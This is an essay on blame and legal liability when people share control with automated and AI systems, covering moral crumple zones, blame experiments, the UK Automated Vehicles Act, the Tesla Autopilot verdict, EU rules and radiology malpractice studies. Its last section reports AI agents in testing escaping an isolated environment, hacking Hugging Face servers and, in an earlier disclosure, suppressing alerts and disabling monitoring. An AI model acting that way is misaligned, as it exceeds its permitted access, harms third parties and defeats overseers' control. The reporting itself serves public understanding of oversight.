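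The limits in the first row are moral as well as technical. A hammer can be used as a weapon, and designers' job includes specifying what a system should not do even though it can. The third row is the rule of proportion that Flemisch and colleagues proposed for automated cars. It is the most useful of the four for judging blame, because it protects a manager who formally has the final say but has no realistic way to use it.

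The links in the last row run in two directions. A forward link means that people know, when they make a decision, that they will be responsible for what the machine does as a result. A backward link means that investigators can trace a harm to the human decisions behind it. Organisations can create backward links with little effort by storing every approval. Forward links take more effort because people need training and time to understand what they are approving. An organisation that creates only backward links will always be able to identify who approved a decision, but that person may not have understood it.

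The group considers all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and treats each as a matter of degree. It does not say how much of each is enough, so an employer could claim to have all four after giving managers a short course and an override button. Counting how often managers catch bad recommendations would be a better check.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human who is blamed despite having limited control over an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame, which limits the damage to the system and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from several high-profile accidents and the press coverage of them.

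*Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a conference summary from the University of Miami School of Law, describes how the promise of a "human in the loop" can make the nearest human look responsible for whatever the machine did. Designers promise that this person's judgment can always overrule the machine. In practice, several people and machines share control, while ideas about responsibility still assume that one person has it.

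The crumple zone and the responsibility gap can occur together, even though one involves blaming the wrong person and the other having nobody to blame. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people who want an answer may settle on the operator, who was present and whose name is in the log.

Not every operator who is blamed is in a crumple zone, since some are careless. A fair investigator could ask how other trained people would have done with the same screen, workload and time. If nearly all of them would have missed the error, blaming this operator is hard to justify. Ideally, the organisation would already have measured this by planting errors in ordinary work.

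Suppose careful staff catch 30% of the planted errors and careless staff catch 5%. A careless person is then only about 1.4 times as likely to miss an error as a careful one (0.95 ÷ 0.70), so a miss is very weak evidence of carelessness. If careful staff catch 95% and careless staff 30%, a careless person is 14 times as likely to miss an error (0.70 ÷ 0.05). The comparison has to be with people doing the job properly, because a whole department can fall into bad habits.

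Misplaced blame also endangers the next user. If a hospital dismisses the pharmacist but keeps matching drugs by name, it has removed the person most likely to check for the same mistake next time.

### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood proposes a way to keep one person clearly responsible for an opaque machine. He argues that people in war and medicine should think of themselves as handlers of AI systems rather than users, on the model of soldiers who work with combat dogs. A well-trained, reliable dog can still do something its handler neither expected nor wanted, and nobody can inspect its reasoning. The handler still decides when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for that decision and for the mistakes that follow.

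Wood writes that "the key is not transparency, but rather familiarity". Handlers should help train the system and try to trick or break it to learn where it fails. In the field, they should halt a strike if they think the system could harm civilians. Afterwards, they should help investigate mistakes and have some say in retraining. Explanations can add to this experience, but Wood warns that they may also create a false sense of security and dull a handler's instincts.

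A handler with all these opportunities would be much better able to control the system than someone who was given it a week ago with a manual. The proposal therefore fits the rule of proportion better than most arrangements that keep a human in the loop. It also makes the power to refuse part of the handler's job, which matters because it is hard to justify blaming someone who could not have refused.

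Familiarity may not help as much with software. A dog gives its handler many small signs before it misbehaves, whereas an AI system may fail without warning. A software update can also change the system overnight, while a dog stays the same from one day to the next. A handler may never see a rare failure in ordinary use. Trying to break the system, as Wood recommends, would help, but it reveals only the failures that someone thinks to provoke.

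Scale is another problem. Wood acknowledges that one fault in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only the people near it. A handler who had to approve hundreds of actions an hour would either restrict the system too much for it to be useful or give it too much freedom to control it. Most organisations also buy models that are already trained. The pharmacist could help to test the agent on the hospital's database, but was not there when the developer trained the model.

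Wood also discusses soldiers' attachment to robots. One bomb-disposal soldier, in tears, brought in a damaged robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. An army that wants its soldiers to bond with machines has to make sure the soldiers will still sacrifice them. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move between vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner.

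The handler model works best as a list of what an organisation must provide before it can hold someone responsible. If it makes people handlers without giving them the training, the time and the right to refuse, they become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. An experiment could test the model's central claim by letting some operators help to train a system and giving others explanations of its outputs, then comparing how well the two groups predict the system's failures in unfamiliar conditions.

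### Whom people blame

Recent experiments seem to disagree about how people assign blame, which is a separate question from how they should. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not specify which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

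In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and took an average of 47.8 points when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human. In the second, they assigned points to another employee. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, this employee received 64.6 points with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one. (One table has 65.6 instead of 64.6, but the reported effect sizes fit the lower figure.) When a filing error had made another team work overtime, the averages were 65.0 and 53.8. The other two studies also found differences, of 9 to 10 points.

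Nyilasy and colleagues attribute much of this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human was freer to choose than the AI, and in the second study this perception statistically accounted for about 44% of the difference. Neither how much of a mind participants thought their teammate had nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained it.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people can blame an AI more than its user. In the first study, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Later studies varied who chose the hacking and also swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human.

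| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human ordered the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI ordered the human to hack | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its user in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who worked with an AI to one who worked with a human colleague. In the first study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants with an AI teammate still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility (52.2 points), but they kept more for themselves than they would have with a human teammate.

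The studies also used different scales. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately and could blame both heavily. On the single scale, reducing the AI's share of the blame increased the human's. Participants who thought that machines can't be responsible for anything could assign the blame only to the human, since the scale didn't include the bank's managers or the software's manufacturer. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the rational answer, but that assumes an AI can bear moral responsibility.

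The most important difference is probably what the stories specified. Carro and Lagnado stated who chose the hacking, and participants mostly blamed whoever chose it. When both sides knowingly took part, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Nyilasy and colleagues left the choice unclear, and participants tended to assume the human had more freedom. If this carries over to real accidents, operators will get the most blame when nobody can reconstruct what happened.

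Blame also depended on which other agents the story included. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests, participants held the user less responsible, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had again asked only for money, but average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. An investigator who describes the machine in more detail may therefore reduce the blame placed on its user.

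These ratings were of imaginary cases and cost the participants nothing. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money. Some participants could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Before choosing, most of them read advice from an AI or a person. Another 633 people then learned what the advice had recommended and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

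Punishers spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. This rose to 6.1 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous, and fell to 4.3 if the decision-maker had followed advice to be selfish. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no measurable difference to the punishment. The punishers did rate AI advisers as slightly less responsible than human ones, by about two points out of 100.

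When a machine's advice is on record, people who follow it may thus be blamed less than those who don't. If the same holds for honest mistakes, a doctor who wrongly overrules a diagnostic model can expect more blame than one who wrongly agrees with it. Agreeing would then be safer for the doctor's reputation, even when the doctor's own judgment is better. The experiment was about selfishness rather than errors, so this is an inference, but hospitals that want independent judgment should take it seriously.

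None of these experiments varied transparency, so the evidence here on whether an explanation itself increases blame is thin and indirect. Nyilasy and colleagues list explainability among the factors that future studies should examine. A direct test would describe the same mistake to several groups of participants and vary whether the operator saw an explanation, whether it contained a clue to the error, and whether there was time to read it. If participants blamed the operator more when there was an explanation that nobody could have read in time, they would be reacting to the fact that an explanation was on record.

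### When an explanation justifies blame

An explanation can make blame fair by giving people knowledge they would otherwise lack. For example, a bank's software might recommend rejecting a loan because the applicant has a "short employment history", when the applicant's file shows twelve years with one employer. The loan officer has the file, ten minutes to decide and permission to overrule the software. An officer who rejected the application anyway would have had the relevant fact and been able to understand it and act on it. The explanation strengthens the case for blame because, without it, the officer might not have known which part of the file to check.

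Changing any one of these details weakens the case. With only 40 seconds, the officer may not reach the right page, and without the file, they can't check the software's reason against anything. If the bank disciplines staff who overrule the software too often, the officer has less authority than it appears. And if the software had really rejected the applicant because of their postcode but gave a false, more acceptable reason, the explanation would have hidden the fact the officer needed.

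Some wrongs can't appear in an explanation of a single case. Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. An officer who sees ten applicants from the second group in a week would expect four or five approvals. But a fair system that approved 60% would approve five or fewer out of ten in about 37% of weeks. Each rejection could come with a sensible reason, and the officer would have no good grounds for suspicion. The bank's compliance department should bear more responsibility for the discrimination because it can compare thousands of applications and could easily find the pattern, even though the officer's name is on every rejection.

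The log might nevertheless contain the same entry, "explanation displayed, recommendation approved", in both the employment case and the discrimination case. For the bank, this entry is a complete backward link, but it doesn't show whether the officer had the knowledge that blame requires.

To find that out, investigators need to know how long the explanation was on the screen, how many other cases were waiting, what evidence the officer had to check it against, and what happened to colleagues who overruled the software. They should also find out how often careful staff catch planted errors when shown the same explanation. An organisation that has never measured this has little basis for claiming that displaying an explanation made its staff responsible.

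People who know they can't check a machine's output may instead have a duty to object to the arrangement. A senior doctor who chooses a diagnostic system and signs its reports unread is responsible for that earlier choice, just as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's pilot is responsible for checking the aircraft before take-off. A junior doctor who uses the same system but had no say in buying it is much less to blame, particularly after reporting the problem.

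Records can also clear people of blame. If the officer relied on a false reason that any careful colleague would have believed, a stored copy of that reason is the best evidence that the fault lies with the software or with whoever approved it. But this protects officers only if they or an independent investigator can see the whole log, including the tests the bank ran before buying the software. If only the bank holds the log, it can release the entry that records the officer's approval and withhold the rest.

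## Legal liability when control is shared

If an applicant sued over a rejected loan, the bank's log could become evidence. Courts have to decide who must pay or be punished, which can differ from who deserves blame. A manufacturer may owe compensation without having done anything wrong, and a careless driver may be immune from prosecution. Laws also differ in what people are expected to know.

| Law | Who must know what | Who pays |
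|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind the car must know where it can safely drive itself, and the person in the driver's seat must notice when it asks them to take over | The insurer pays victims first, then can recover the money from whoever was responsible |
| Florida law, in *Benavides v. Tesla* | The driver must watch the road, and the manufacturer must allow for drivers who don't | Each pays a share set by the jury, and the manufacturer may also owe punitive damages |
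| EU AI Act | The provider must disclose the system's limits, and the overseer must be able to understand them | Companies that break the rules pay fines, which don't go to victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible | The manufacturer, even if it was not at fault |

### Immunity until the car asks for help

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who is in a position to control a car but isn't controlling it because the car is driving itself. If the government has authorised the self-driving feature and the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, as the law firm SHMA explains. Regulators can fine this company or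 withdraw the car's authorisation.

The immunity is narrow. According to PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a British road safety charity, the user-in-charge still has to keep the car roadworthy and take over when the car alerts them to. The immunity also doesn't cover the person's condition or qualifications, so police can still charge a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence.

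The car issues a transition demand to tell the person to take control within a set time, called the transition period. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity ends once the car has issued a valid demand and the transition period has run out. The Act doesn't fix the period in seconds. The table uses an assumed period of ten seconds, during which a car travelling at 70 mph covers about 310 metres.

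| Time since the demand | What happens | Is the person immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car, still driving itself, drifts into the next lane | Yes |
| 6 seconds | The person has just taken over, finds the car too close to a lorry and hits it | Yes, unless careless driving after taking over contributed |
| 13 seconds | The person hasn't responded, and the car hits a lorry | No, though prosecutors still have to prove an offence |

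Under the rule in the middle row, people are not liable for a crash that the car had already made unavoidable before the handover. The last row shows that in Britain, liability can return to a person when the time allowed for taking over runs out, even if nobody has taken control. In the HAVEit project, by contrast, the automation withdrew only after it detected that the driver had taken over. The British approach follows the rule of proportion only if the time allowed is long enough for an ordinary person to look up, understand the traffic and steer.

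The Act also regulates what people learn before they drive. Each authorisation must specify how to switch the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Net Zero Compare notes that misleading marketing of automated vehicles becomes an offence. Companies can also commit an offence by withholding safety information from the regulator. These duties address the problem faced by the Lion Air pilots, whose manual left out MCAS.

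Compensation for victims is a separate matter from immunity from prosecution. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Victims therefore don't have to work out first whether a sensor, a software update or a map caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company responsible. For cars with no user-in-charge, the law firm Ashfords lists the licensed operator, the self-driving entity and the insurer as parties that might have to pay.

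The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025, the government announced plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no private motorist could rely on the immunity in 2026. Someone using today's driver-assistance features is still legally the driver.

### A third of the fault for the manufacturer

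George McGee was also still the driver on 25 April 2019, when he drove a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he suffered severe injuries.

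In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67% (Claims Journal, 2026). According to a blog post from Marquette University Law School, the victims' lawyers mainly argued that the design was flawed because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and because its checks on whether drivers were paying attention were inadequate. The verdict suggests that the jury agreed. There were also suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, but the percentages don't show how the jury viewed that claim.

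Research on supervision had shown for decades that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works, and a car's manufacturer can do more about this than any one driver can. This weakens Tesla's argument that it shouldn't have to answer for a distracted driver, because such distraction is common and foreseeable. McGee still got two-thirds of the fault, but the verdict prevented him from becoming a moral crumple zone.

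The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

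Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own percentage of the damages, so the other $86 million or so was McGee's share, and he had already settled with the victims. Few drivers could pay anything like that amount. In such a case, every ten percentage points of fault that a jury moves from the manufacturer to the driver shift about $13 million of compensation from a party that can afford it to one that probably can't.

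The percentages can also affect punitive damages, which Florida generally limits to three times the compensation. The limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation, or $387 million if based on the full $129 million. The jury's award fell well between the two. Tesla argued that the award broke Florida law, but the trial judge, Beth Bloom, let it stand.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Bloom, to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025). In February 2026, she refused and ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed, and on 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in the federal appeals court. The court could still overturn the jury's findings, and they don't bind juries in other Autopilot cases.

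The 33% is a judgment about fault in one crash, so it isn't comparable to Douer and Meyer's human share. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%.

### What an overseer must be able to do

In a lawsuit like this, a court examines a design after somebody has died. The EU's AI Act sets requirements in advance for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses borrowers or job applicants and some AI in medical devices. It divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

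The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the known risks and the measures for human oversight. When appropriate, they must also include performance for specific groups of people. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the article doesn't guarantee a reason for every decision.

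The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies the list to the bank's lending software.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for loan officers |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | They know that it often misreads the income of self-employed people |
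| Remain aware of automation bias | They practise on old applications that the software got wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | They know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They can approve a loan the software rejected without damaging their careers |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | They can halt automatic rejections and send the applications to staff |

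For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless a legal exception applies. If each person misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match 1% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, however, because the same blurred photograph could mislead both of them.

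The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These requirements come close to the rule of proportion, but neither article specifies how much time an overseer should get for each decision. Lawyers could argue that a loan officer with 20 seconds per application lacks the necessary support, or that the system isn't "effectively overseen", but an explicit time requirement would be easier to enforce.

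The duty concerning automation bias may be the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An inspector can check whether staff attended a course on automation bias, but not whether they were aware of it while approving a particular loan. It would be better to require deployers to report how many planted errors their staff catch.

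None of these duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have begun in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates.

| Type of system | New date | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Assessing borrowers or job applicants |
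| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Some diagnostic software |

The regulation gives delayed technical standards and national arrangements as reasons, which is understandable. However, systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private bank that installs lending software in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

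Once the duties apply, fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Someone harmed by the software gets none of this money and has to claim compensation under a different law.

### Proving a defect that nobody can explain

For physical injuries, that law will often be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

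The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. As the legal publisher Chambers notes, manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The directive therefore gives claimants a right to evidence and, in some circumstances, a presumption in their favour.

Suppose the hospital's database agent went on the European market in 2027, and a patient who received ten times the intended dose of morphine sues the company that sells it. The case could proceed as follows:

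1. The patient shows that the agent merged two strengths of morphine shortly before the overdose. This makes the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as tests on drugs with similar names. It can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
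4. If the company discloses everything but the agent is still too complex to explain, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The patient must face excessive difficulty in proving the point and show that it is likely.
5. The company can rebut a presumption, for instance by proving that the agent flagged the different strengths and a hospital employee changed the dose later.

Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that ignores it could therefore find it harder to defend a compensation claim.

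A presumption determines who loses if neither side can explain what happened, without establishing that the agent was defective. It makes sense for the manufacturer to bear that risk, because it chose to sell a system that is hard to explain and can spread the cost across all its customers. But a presumption could also make companies pay for some harms their products didn't cause, so the patient still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

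This kind of transparency comes too late to help the pharmacist, because the company discloses its tests to a court after the overdose. Article 13 would have the company inform the hospital beforehand. A company that expects to disclose an embarrassing test in court may fix the fault first, but it may also be tempted not to run the test.

Unlike Florida law, the directive also bars a manufacturer from paying an innocent victim less because someone else contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car defective in a crash like McGee's, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The directive itself doesn't provide for punitive damages.

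Its protection has gaps because a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes customers bear such losses. In Utah, Nolla's contract bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm to patients.

Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes one, injured people there may have to rely on the old law, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies directly.

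The directive also doesn't cover a hospital or doctor who uses sound software badly. Patients in these cases must usually prove negligence under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026).

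### The radiologist who missed what the AI found

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, an AI's output may become evidence against the doctor. A 2025 experiment in NEJM AI by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how much such evidence affects potential jurors. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or, in another version, cancer.

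AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages of participants who thought that a radiologist who missed an abnormality had failed in their duty of care. Some participants read a version of the case without AI. In the other versions, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants also learned one of the AI's error rates.

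| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist when an AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed. An AI that also missed the bleed did not significantly help the defence. Using AI could therefore weaken a radiologist's legal position when the two disagree, without helping much when they agree.

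Knowing that half of the AI's alerts were false removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, knowing either error rate lowered the percentages by only 6 to 7 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have responded differently to the two cases because they saw the conditions and their outcomes as differing in seriousness.

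Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). On this account, giving the error rates corrected this unrealistic assumption. But the 50% figure isn't obviously a good defence. If half of the alerts are false, each one still means an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to take a second look. The 1% figure is a better defence, because an abnormality missed by a system that rarely misses one was probably hard to see.

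A court should be told more than one error rate and how often other radiologists miss the same abnormality. Otherwise, either side could choose the figure that best supports its case.

The same research team later tested whether the order of work matters. Nearly 300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan once without the AI and again with it. A hospital that asks for an independent first judgment, a form of cognitive forcing, may therefore also protect its doctors in court.

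These experiments measure first reactions to short stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Still, fear of a lawsuit gives doctors another reason to follow the AI's alerts against their own judgment, which may put patients through unnecessary tests.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A radiologist or driver is at least at the controls. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had requested the break-in and no overseer had approved it. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident.

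California's suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026). Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also alleges that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026). Bonta described the hack as one of 80 known incidents (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

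OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

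OpenAI announced the break-in, so that is not in dispute. A court has yet to rule on the allegations that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonably weak, that its statements were deceptive and that any of this amounts to a public nuisance.

Pusateri's point about other labs could help either side. If OpenAI took the same precautions as its competitors, punishing OpenAI alone may seem unfair. Matching competitors isn't a complete defence, though, because a whole industry can be careless. And if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. California would still have to show that better precautions were available and that OpenAI should have taken them.

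The case also raises the question of liability for testing before release, which the European laws largely leave out. The Product Liability Directive covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, and the AI Act mostly exempts testing before that point. Yet a company may give an experimental agent more freedom than it would give a customer's agent. Under the rule of proportion, the developer should bear most of the responsibility for what happens in its own tests, because it chooses the model, the task and the barriers around them.

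Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The suit cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such admissions is legitimate, and they may be the best evidence available. But if developers conclude that publishing a failure mainly helps the people suing them, they will publish less. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to withhold such reports by making them compulsory and punishing concealment more heavily than the failure itself.
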